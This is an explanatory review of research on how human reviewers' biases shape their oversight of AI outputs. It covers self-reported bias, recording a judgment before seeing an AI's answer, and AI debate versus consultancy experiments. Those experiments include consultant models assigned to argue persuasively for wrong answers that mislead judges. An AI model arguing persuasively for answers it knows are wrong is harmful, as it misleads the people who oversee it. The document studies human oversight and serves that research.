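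More biased participants also tended to report more influence. How selectively people discarded ballots accounted for about 24% of the variation in their average ratings (an adjusted R² of 0.239, or a correlation of about 0.49). McKenna again asked new people to rate one participant each after seeing that participant's party and decisions. These peers gave higher ratings than the participants had given themselves, 2.0 against 1.4, and McKenna concludes that people underreport their own bias. But the peers' ratings were much less closely related to how biased each participant had been (an adjusted R² of 0.051, or a correlation of about 0.23), so the participants' own ratings were more useful for identifying who was most biased.

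McKenna tried to rule out the possibility that participants knew they were biased and hid it. In this test, 392 new people judged ten ambiguous ballots and, for each ballot, made nine choices between two lottery tickets. One ticket paid a cent for every percentage point of participants who discarded the ballot. The other paid a fixed sum, which rose from 10 to 90 cents over the nine choices. Someone who expects 41% of participants to discard a ballot should switch from the first ticket to the second when the fixed sum reaches 50 cents. The point where people switch therefore shows how many participants they expect to discard the ballot.

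Participants who favoured their own party's ballots also tended to expect other people to reject the opposing party's (a correlation of 0.40). McKenna takes this as a sign that they sincerely thought the opposing party's ballots were worse. The ratings of influence were much the same as before. Participants reported no influence on 79.6% of ballots, and the most biased people reported more influence. But the tickets rewarded only honest guesses about other people, so participants lost nothing by giving a false answer about themselves. Some may have known they were favouring their side and preferred not to say so.

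It is also unclear how much of the bias came from what people wanted. Republicans had less trust in elections than Democrats, and people with less trust discarded ballots more selectively. Someone who believes the other party cheats might be more suspicious of its smudged ballots even if she did not care who won. Hutmacher and colleagues found the same confusion of wishes and beliefs throughout the field.

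The ballot task may have produced better self-reports than the forecasts because its violations were easier to notice. A participant who throws out a clean ballot knows she has broken a rule, but she breaks no rule by moving her forecast nine points instead of eleven. If this is the reason, people who check AI outputs against a clear specification should be better at noticing their own bias than people who judge how plausible or good an output is. Nobody has tested this with AI outputs.

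### Biases that people are willing to defend

Most of this research assumes that people would rather not be biased. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) questioned that assumption in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. They counted a belief as biased if considerations other than its accuracy had affected it, and looked for cases where people might think this was right. In their first two studies, participants judged propositions such as "God exists" and "people have free will". When participants thought their evidence did not favour a proposition, they still believed it 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for the beliefs they thought did the most moral good, and on average they felt justified in holding those beliefs.

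The next study tested whether people could report a bias that the researchers had induced. Cusimano and Lombrozo used two real studies of restaurant tipping, both done in Houston in the 1990s with similar methods. One reported that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of 1,070 participants read about one study, and only some learned its result. Participants rated the quality of the study that found a racial difference at 3.8 out of 7 when they knew only its methods and aims, and at 3.5 when they also knew its result. Ratings of the other study were the same either way.

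Prior beliefs are an unlikely explanation because people in a pilot survey expected the unwelcome result, guessing that Black customers tipped less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about motives than the ballot task.

Participants who had marked the study down also reported why. They rated the influence of their concern about racial disrespect at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 among those who had not seen the result and 3.4 among those who read that there was no racial difference. Ratings for a similar concern about sex, which neither result had raised, did not vary in this way. Across all groups, 74% of participants said the concern about race had influenced them by the right amount.

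In a further study with 700 people, participants overall thought that a wish to be respectful had affected others more than themselves. This blind spot disappeared among those who declined to believe the finding of a racial difference, who rated themselves and others almost equally. The usual gap remained for wishful thinking, which the researchers described as being affected by how desirable a result would be. A last study, with 800 people, found similar awareness when the topic was the effects of puberty blockers on adolescents with gender dysphoria. People who worried most about one type of mistake, such as treating a teenager who later regrets it, were slower to accept evidence that might lead to it. They tended to name that worry as an influence, and more than three quarters thought they had given it the right weight.

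These participants may have inferred their bias instead of observing it. The question in the tipping study reminded participants of the moral view they had just expressed, and someone who had read about race and then given a low rating could easily have connected the two. A correct inference is still as useful as a correct observation to an organisation that wants to know whether a reviewer was biased.

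A more serious limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose the biases that people were most likely to admit. Suppose the loan officer sets aside the AI's prediction of default because she believes banks should support small local businesses. She would probably say so if asked. If she set it aside because of her bonus, she would be less likely to say so, since she would not regard that as a good reason. A question on the review form would therefore reveal her principles more reliably than her financial interests.

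People who admit a bias also do not always want to correct it, and most of these participants would have made the same judgment again. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest reminding people of the value of impartiality, but they knew of no research that had tried it. They also warn against assuming that such people are reasoning badly. A reviewer who demands more evidence before approving an AI's medical advice than before rejecting it may be responding sensibly to the harm that bad advice could do. She should still separate how likely the advice is to be correct from how sure she needs to be before a patient follows it.

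### Ranking people and measuring their bias

The broadest test so far gives a more hopeful picture than research on the blind spot. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, people's reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware of it. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can also detect biases in what they see by introspection, which researchers had widely assumed was impossible. These results show that people can often tell when something has affected their judgment, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the person would prefer not to know. In anchoring,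 for example, which was one of the 11 biases, an irrelevant number affects a person's estimate, but the person has no reason to want the estimate to be close to that number.

The hopeful and discouraging findings could both be right if people can tell whether they are more or less biased than usual but underestimate how biased they are. Suppose five loan officers overestimate the chance of repayment by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percentage points because of their bonuses, and report that the bonus added 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Their reports rank the officers correctly and have a correlation of 1.0 with the true biases, but every officer has understated her bias by four fifths.

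There is fair evidence that people can rank their biases. Morris and colleagues found correlations similar to those in McKenna's ballot task, and the people in the tipping experiments who had most reason to report a moral bias did so. McKenna's forecasting tasks were an exception, as people's reports did not distinguish between accepting good news and accepting bad news.

The evidence that people understate their bias is weaker than it seems. It consists mainly of people rating themselves as less biased than they rate others, or than others rate them, and in both cases the higher ratings may be the inaccurate ones. A self-rating of 1.4 out of 5 can't be judged too low on its own, because nobody has defined how many discarded ballots it stands for. Researchers could settle the matter by asking a question whose answer they can check. For example, they could ask people how many of their discarded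 ballots they would have kept if the votes had been for their own candidate, and compare the answers with how they treated similar ballots for that candidate.

### What the answer is worth on one decision

Suppose loan officers' reports of how much their bonuses influence them correlate at 0.4 with the actual effect, towards the upper end of what Morris and colleagues found. The reports would then account for 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in how biased the officers are. Even 0.4 is probably too high, since the officers have a reason to deny the influence.

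Officers' reports of how much they were influenced are of some use for comparing them. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two officers chosen at random, the one who reports more influence is the more biased 63% of the time. A bank with 100 officers might double-check the 20 who report the most influence. This group would include about eight of the 20 most biased officers and miss the other twelve. A group of 20 picked at random would include about four.

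An officer who wants to correct one decision gets less help. Return to the bakery loan, where she put the chance of repayment at 77% and the bank lends only above 70%. Suppose that, in decisions like this one, a bonus adds 10 percentage points to an officer's estimate on average, with a standard deviation of 10. (These figures are invented.) Before anyone asks her about it, the best guess is that her estimate should have been 67%. Her answer changes that guess as follows:

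| What she reports | Best guess of the points added by her bonus | Corrected chance of repayment | Chance that the unbiased figure is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks her | 10 | 67% | 62% |
| Unusually strong influence (one standard deviation above average) | 14 | 63% | 78% |
| Unusually weak influence (one standard deviation below average) | 6 | 71% | 46% |

Her answer is worth having because it can change the decision, but it reduces the uncertainty only slightly. The standard deviation falls from 10 points to about 9.2, so an officer who reports a strong influence may have added anything from nothing to more than 30 points. The reduction may be even smaller for a single decision, because the correlation of 0.49 in the ballot task was between averages over 40 ballots, and one rating of one ballot is probably less accurate.

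The calculation also depends on the typical effect of a bonus, which the officer cannot learn by asking herself. If a bonus typically adds 2 points instead of 10, an officer who feels unusually influenced should correct her estimate by much less, even though the correlation between reports and actual bias could be 0.4 in either case. To measure the typical effect, the bank would have to compare the estimates of officers who stand to gain from a loan with those of officers who do not.

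## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer or your own stake

The bank could record the loan officer's opinion before she sees the AI's answer or learns how the decision would affect her bonus, instead of asking her afterwards how much either one swayed her.

The bank would hide the AI's prediction at first to keep it from influencing her. She reads the file and writes down her verdict, main reasons and confidence level. Then she sees the prediction and makes her final decision, and the bank keeps both answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this routine for accountants, who would enter a conclusion, the key evidence and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the screen showed the AI's output.

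To keep the officer's stake from influencing her, the bank would hide the stake instead. If it pays bonuses on only some loans, she would judge the file before finding out whether this loan carried one.

Researchers have tested both procedures, but almost never together. Experiments that hid people's stake gave them a clear motive but involved no AI. Experiments that hid the AI's answer provide direct evidence about oversight, though participants seldom had a reason to prefer one answer.

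### Judging before you know what pays

Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen varied when advisors learned of their commission in *Bribing the Self* (2020). What advisors learned first tended to carry more weight, so a commission they learned of late had less effect on their advice. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, then had over 9,000 participants play a similar game and let most of them say in which order they wanted the information.

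An advisor in this game recommends one of two products to a client who knows nothing about either. Product A has a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B has an 80% chance of paying $2 if it is good and a 40% chance if it is poor, and the two are equally likely. The advisor sees the result of one draw from B. If the draw pays $2, the chance that B is good rises to two thirds. B then has a 67% chance of paying the client, so it is the better recommendation. If the draw pays nothing, B's chance of paying falls to 50% and A is better. The advisor also earns 15 cents for recommending one particular product, which may be the wrong one for the client.

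The researchers first randomised the order in which 299 advisors learned of the commission and saw the draw. Among those with a conflict of interest, 79% recommended the product that paid them if they learned of the commission before seeing the draw, and 62% did so if they saw the draw first. When the commission and the draw favoured the same product, the order made almost no difference. All the advisors knew about the commission by the time they gave their advice, so the gap depended on whether they had seen the draw before learning of the commission. In a further test, advisors who saw both pieces of information at once behaved like those who saw the commission first.

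Even with the better order, most advisors with a conflict of interest recommended the option that paid them more. Some presumably knew that they were giving bad advice, and changing the order can't prevent that. The advisors also judged the draw only in their heads. Writing the judgment down might have made them more likely to stick to it, but the researchers did not test that.

In the main experiments, advisors said which order they preferred and had a 75% chance of getting it. When the choice was free, 55% of people who worked in finance or law asked to see the evidence first, as did 45% of a general online sample. To find out who cared about the order, the researchers charged five cents, a third of the commission, for one of the two options. Among people charged for seeing the evidence first, 30% still chose it, while 41% of those charged for seeing the commission first still chose that.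 If these two groups were alike, about 29% of people would take whichever order was free.

Many of those who chose to see the evidence first seem to have foreseen their own bias. When asked why, 41% of the online participants and 53% of the professionals who made this choice said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 5% and 7% of those who chose to see the commission first. One participant wanted to learn the commission later "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed". In a later task, 55% of those who had chosen the evidence first also chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with about 31% of the others.

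It is harder to know what the rest were thinking. About 36% of the people who chose to see the commission first said they were interested in it, but they may have wanted room to talk themselves into recommending it or just to know what they would earn. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia therefore let outsiders, who would see neither the draw nor the commission, choose the order for an advisor. Of the outsiders who earned money from self-serving advice, 58% put the commission first, compared with 44% of those who earned money from good advice. So some people understand how the order affects advice, and many of them probably prefer the one that leaves their bias in place. But the 44% picked an order that worked against their own interests, which suggests that many others don't anticipate the effect.

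Advisors were less likely to recommend the product that paid them a commission when they saw the evidence before the commission, whichever order they had asked for. The drop was about 10 percentage points among those who had wanted to see the commission first and about 9 points among those who had wanted the evidence first. Advisors who acted more selfishly in a separate task were also somewhat more likely to ask for the commission first. A bank that made the procedure optional would therefore miss some of the officers who most needed it.

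The experiment provides less clear evidence on whether advisors deceived themselves. After giving their advice, they estimated the chance that B was poor. A draw that paid nothing should have raised this from 50% to 75%. The researchers' estimates imply that an unwelcome draw of this kind would have raised it to about 59% among advisors who chose and got the evidence first, and about 57% among those who chose and got the commission first. Yet the two groups' recommendations differed by nearly 20 points. Much of that gap may reflect how willing advisors were to act against the evidence rather than how they interpreted it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call their evidence of extra self-serving distortion weak.

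Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 did not significantly change the effect of the order, but each advisor played only once. In a planned replication with the same title, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) will have at least 300 people play many rounds in a laboratory and see the outcome of each. This should show whether the order still matters once advisors know the game well, but the sample is too small to say much about which order people prefer.

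The loan officer could not use this procedure if her contract promised a bonus on every loan, because she would already know her stake. The procedure suits reviewers whose stake changes from case to case. For example, someone comparing answers from her own company's model and a competitor's could grade them all before learning which model wrote each one.

### Judging before you see the AI's answer

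Many organisations show people the AI's answer before they record a judgment. In Catalonia, officials use RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. They see its assessment and then confirm or change it, without recording a judgment of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The system's assessment may act as an anchor, a starting point from which officials adjust too little.

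Agudo and colleagues asked lay participants to judge criminal cases with the help of a fictitious AI. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants, and the AI contradicted the statements in the third case. Across two experiments, the AI's errors reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw its assessment before giving their own judgment.

This agreed with earlier results that Agudo and colleagues describe. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People predicted most accurately when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another afterwards. When people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were also less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though some still did.

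Later tests have gone less well. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote their own response before seeing one from an AI, but this did not offset the harm from the AI's fabrications. Participants relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra step, which they had found tiring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three measures designed to make them think harder reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

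Doctors may do slightly worse by going first. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they used an AI as a first opinion and 82% when they judged first and used it as a second opinion, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Clinicians without AI scored 75% and the AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who held on to their own views were more likely to lower their scores than raise them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar results for the two orders, but from only eight specialists.

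In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to search 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image, and eight had to record their own diagnoses first. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that recorded their own diagnoses first. Recording a diagnosis first seems to have reduced anchoring on the AI's answers, but accuracy was about the same, at 91% and 90%.

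The eight who went first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The AI was probably right in about two thirds of those cases. Its answers were correct for 94% of findings and the radiologists' final answers for 90%, and they differed on 11%. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be right, so the AI was right on about 7.5% of all findings and the radiologists on about 3.5%. (The "correct" answer was itself a majority vote of other radiologists, on deliberately difficult images.)

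The radiologists may have been defending their diagnoses, or may not have wanted to reopen a form they had just completed. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues studied in 2026 were much more flexible, moving on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether or not this improved their estimate. They had given their first estimates two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten many of them, and adjusting a percentage is easier than reversing a yes or no.

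### How a recommendation changes the evidence people require

A recommendation can also have effects that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some versions with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but received no recommendation.

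Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. Their threshold for saying yes was 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations lower than that of people working alone. Participants who knew more about this type of task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold was no different.

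Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but a lower criterion is not always worse. People working alone were very reluctant to say yes, with a criterion of about 1.2, where zero means no leaning either way. The recommendations therefore moved people closer to the middle. Whether that is good depends on which mistake does more harm. A loan officer who approves on weaker evidence because the AI predicted repayment will reject fewer applicants who would repay, but will also lend to more who won't.

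The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 below that of people working alone and 0.10 above that of the group given plain recommendations, but neither difference was significant. The hypothesis-driven group took much longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9. Its members never saw a recommendation, so their results cannot show whether people who decide first keep the same standard after seeing the AI's answer. The participants also had no reason to want a theme to be present.

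### A record to check and a position to defend

For detecting motivated reasoning, the main benefit of recording a judgment first may be the record itself. The bank cannot tell from the officer's final figure of 77% for the bakery whether she discounted the AI's prediction or was more confident to begin with. If she wrote down 80% before seeing the prediction, the bank can calculate that she treated an AI with a 75% record as if it were right only 55% of the time. She can do the same calculation without relying on her memory of what she thought an hour ago.

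The record does not show why she marked the AI down. She may have had good reason to think it misjudges bakeries. Her bonus may also have already influenced the 80%, unless the bank hid the bonus from her too. And if the AI makes the same mistake she did, as happened with some of the pathologists, the two answers will agree and the record will look reassuring.

Writing down a figure can also create a motive. Once the officer has written down 80%, she may want it to be right, even if she had no preference about the bakery before. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether recording an estimate reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a mistaken first opinion. Overconfident reviewers are probably most at risk of sticking with a mistaken estimate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little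 on an accurate AI.

To avoid this, the bank could combine the officer's recorded 80% with the AI's record and calculate the 57% itself, instead of asking her to revise her figure. She would then have no chance to defend it. This works only if she is right about as often as her confidence implies, and if she and the AI tend to make different mistakes.

### Telling reviewers in advance that they must explain themselves

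The bank could also tell the officer, before she opens the file, that she will have to justify her decision. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, a warning reduced errors only when it came in advance, perhaps because people who find out later can only defend what they already think. But the participants in those experiments had no preferred answer, and an officer who has one may respond to the warning by building a better case for it.

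The audience for the explanation probably matters too. If the officer knows that her manager wants more loans approved, having to answer to him gives her another reason to approve. An auditor whose views she cannot guess would be safer.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat hypothesize that people process AI advice with less bias when they know in advance that they will be held accountable. To test this, they designed a version of their earlier survey experiment on dismissing a teacher in which some participants, chosen at random, know they will be accountable. The conference abstract gives no result.

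Accountability could also backfire by making reviewers worry about how they look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on an AI less when a human resources evaluator could see how much they used it. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the AI recommendations that a comparison group had accepted. The workers did not have to justify anything, so the drop came from being observed. A bank might get the same result if it asked its officers to explain their decisions only when they agreed with the AI. It would do better to ask for an explanation either way.

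### Which order suits which review

If the reviewer's stake varies and the organisation can hide it, keeping it from her until she has judged the evidence takes little effort and has good experimental support. The organisation should impose this order, since many people would choose to learn their stake first.

Whether to hide the AI's answer depends largely on how good the AI is. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong, so the two orders would be equally accurate with an AI that was right two thirds of the time. With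 so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance, and the threshold would differ for another task, but the same reasoning applies. A reviewer who knows much less than the AI will often do better to see its answer at once, while one whose job is to catch an unproven system's mistakes should usually judge first.

An organisation with a very accurate AI might still want to know whether its reviewers favour welcome answers. It could hide the AI's answer at first on a random sample of cases and show it immediately on the rest. This would produce records to check without tiring reviewers on every case. Because nobody could predict which cases would be sampled, reviewers could not save their care for those alone.

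All these experiments used questions that people could try to answer themselves. A reviewer checking a long program or research report from an AI often cannot write her own version first. She could instead write down, before opening it, which tests it must pass and what kinds of faults would make her reject it. That would make it harder to relax her standard for an output she likes, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

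## Reading arguments for both answers before deciding

The loan officer could also imagine the case she never sees, in which the AI predicts repayment. The psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this kind of exercise in 1984 and called it "consider the opposite". They thought several biases in social judgment arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, participants assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

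According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, participants judging evidence considered whether they would have had the same opinion of a study's quality if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This question gives a reviewer something to do, whereas an appeal to fairness names a standard she probably thinks she already meets. The question worked better even though the appeal to fairness made the experimenters' hopes more obvious, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the difference.

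Researchers disagree about why the exercise works. According to the same review, people may split the difference between two possibilities, become less sure and pick a middle answer, or judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. If either of the first two explanations is right, the exercise would move people towards the middle whether or not they were biased to begin with, so an officer who had correctly arrived at 57% would drift towards 50%. The alternative also has to be believable, since people's judgments didn't improve when researchers asked them to explain a possibility that seemed implausible. It doesn't have to be the exact opposite, though. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites research in which considering any other outcome helped about as much, but finds little evidence that the strategy improves doctors' reasoning.

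People may also do better with someone else's counter-arguments than with their own. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 251 people information and later told them it was false. Reading arguments against the information did more to move their opinions back towards where they had started than writing their own explanation or learning about belief perseverance bias. But the arguments all pushed people in the direction the researchers wanted, whereas a reviewer who reads an AI's arguments for two answers doesn't know which arguments she should resist.

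None of these studies involved AI outputs. Three more recent ones did.

### Two arguments and a chatbot

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, studied how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. The workers gave an answer and a probability, questioned a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the AI was right most of the time, and its own answer was right on exactly three of each worker's four questions. Half of the workers also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

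Reading both arguments made workers follow the AI less. On average, workers who read both multiplied their odds on the AI's answer by about 2.9, while the others multiplied theirs by about 5. A worker who started out 50% confident in that answer would have ended at 74% after reading both arguments and at 83% otherwise. When the AI was wrong, workers who had read both were right more often than the others, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

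Overall, 73% of the final answers were right in the group that read both arguments and 69% in the other group, a gap that chance could explain. The AI alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than it would have by copying the AI's answers.

The workers who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores, which measure the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). These averages probably sum the squared gaps for both answers, which would make them twice as large as under the more usual formula. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right. In a simplified example using the usual formula, a reviewer who gives every AI answer a 75% chance of being right scores 0.19 if the AI is right three times in four, while a more cautious reviewer who always says 60% scores 0.21. If the AI is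 right only half the time, the cautious reviewer does better, scoring 0.26 against 0.31.

Catching the AI's mistakes was hard for everyone. Each of the 192 workers saw one wrong AI answer, and 72 of them (38%) got that question right. Of those 72, 40 had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer from several of its replies. For another 20, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so they may have succeeded by agreeing with it. A more capable AI that was consistently wrong would leave fewer contradictions to find.

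### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on mostly the same subjects. For each question they gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might look into when checking its answer.

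The list didn't help. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, both about as often as the AI. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

After doing the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was true even of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer on most of the questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a legal answer might state three rules correctly but misapply the last one. A reader who looked up the rules would find that all three were correct, and could become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

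This looks like confirmation bias, but even without it, people could become more confident in a wrong answer by giving too much weight to the true claims they find in it. Finding several true claims is some evidence for the conclusion if wrong answers usually contain more false claims than right ones. The freelancers' research was somewhat useful, since they raised their confidence less when the AI was wrong. Ten other people, who researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer, averaged 73%. That group is too small to prove much, but its result suggests that the freelancers gained very little from having both an AI's answer and 20 minutes to check it.

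A reviewer who looks for her own evidence after seeing an answer may therefore be checking only the case for that answer. To consider the opposite, she also needs someone to show her the case for the other answer.

### Debate before a judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that scientists had already checked. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The AI systems were all versions of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The judges read the systems' arguments over three rounds and could ask them questions.

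Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With a consultant, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335.

The consultant argued for a randomly assigned side, which was often the wrong answer the judge already favoured. In the 90 sessions where this happened, judges ended with the right answer only 18.9% of the time, compared with 74.7% when the consultant argued against their mistake. This resembles the false confirmations that Rosenbacke found among doctors. When the consultant agreed with their mistake, judges with mainstream views reached the right answer in only 9.3% of sessions, compared with 27.7% for sceptics, though each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions.

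When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, about half of the judges who had given that answer abandoned it.

Debate did better than consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second difference was not statistically significant. With debate, sceptics improved from 62.0% to 69.0%, almost exactly as much as mainstream judges did. Debate's advantage was smaller among sceptics because they also improved somewhat with a consultant, while mainstream judges got worse. Rahman and colleagues could not show that the two groups differed in how much more they gained from debate than from consultancy.

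Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded early research into them. Participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, so that the researchers could recruit roughly equal numbers with true and false general beliefs. Each person then judged one question.

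Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Part of the improvement after debate may come from people abandoning a wrong answer without finding a good reason for the right one. Those who began with a false general belief were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. Confusion that left them guessing would also have raised their accuracy, to 50%. But people who began with a true belief improved too, from 62% to 70%, which confusion would not explain, although this increase was not statistically significant by itself.

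The published figures from both experiments also show where debate's advantage over consultancy came from:

| Experiment and format | Judges who started wrong and ended right | Judges who started right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |

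Debate did better than consultancy because fewer people abandoned a correct answer. It did not correct more mistakes overall in either experiment. This makes sense if hearing the other side mainly protects people from a persuasive but wrong argument. It is less encouraging for a reviewer who starts out wrong and confident. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who were wrong and highly confident, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultation, a difference that could be due to chance.

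These are averages, however, and a consultant corrects a mistake only when it happens to disagree with the judge. A reviewer whose AI agrees with her mistake is much more likely to correct it after a debate. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, 45% corrected it after a debate, compared with 18.9% when a consultant had agreed with them.

### Why the results differ

Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from showing people both arguments, while the other two teams found clear gains from debate. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their different baselines. Recchia and colleagues used an AI that gave its best answer, which was right 75% of the time. The other teams told their consultants which answer to defend, so the consultants were right only about half the time. People who trust such a consultant will do badly, so almost any other method will look good by comparison.

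Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. Judges were right about 84% of the time when a consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant had been right three times in four, judges would have scored about 72%, slightly more than the 70% they reached with debate. The two methods would tie if the consultant were right 70% of the time. This assumes judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, but in practice they would probably learn to trust it more.

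By that reasoning, reading both arguments does little for a reviewer who wants the highest average score from a good AI. It is more useful for catching the AI's mistakes, since it helped workers in Recchia and colleagues' study on exactly the questions where the AI was wrong.

The debates were also better in the later studies. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 are more capable than GPT-3.5, and each side could attack the other's claims over three rounds. In Recchia and colleagues' study, workers read two separate arguments with no replies, then talked to a chatbot that could keep defending its own answer. GPT-4o also had sources to cite, which gave judges facts they may not have known.

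The tasks also left different amounts of room to improve. Carro and colleagues' debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, below chance, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half the participants held a false belief about the subject. Recchia and colleagues' workers started at about 55%, but most could not check a claim about Lojban grammar or contract law, however well the AI presented it.

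Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a debate, or any similar method, than with a modern AI that argued for the answer it preferred. The experiment by Carro and colleagues does not settle whether judges would do better, because its consultants also defended assigned answers.

### Judges with a belief and judges with a wish

All three teams measured what people already believed, not what they wanted to be true. In Recchia and colleagues' studies, the relevant belief was that the AI is usually right, which is closer to automation bias than to motivated reasoning. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people had weak opinions. Rahman and colleagues came closest to studying a motive, because some people care a lot about being right about COVID-19. But their sceptics started out almost as accurate as their mainstream judges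 (62% against 64%), so the two groups' differing views seem to have had little effect on how they judged these claims.

The loan officer's bonus could change how she uses a debate. According to Kunda, people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe before they can believe it. An AI that argues for repayment would give the loan officer that case, and perhaps a better one than she could have made herself. But the argument for default might also make her preferred answer harder to defend. Nobody in these experiments had a stake in the verdict, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

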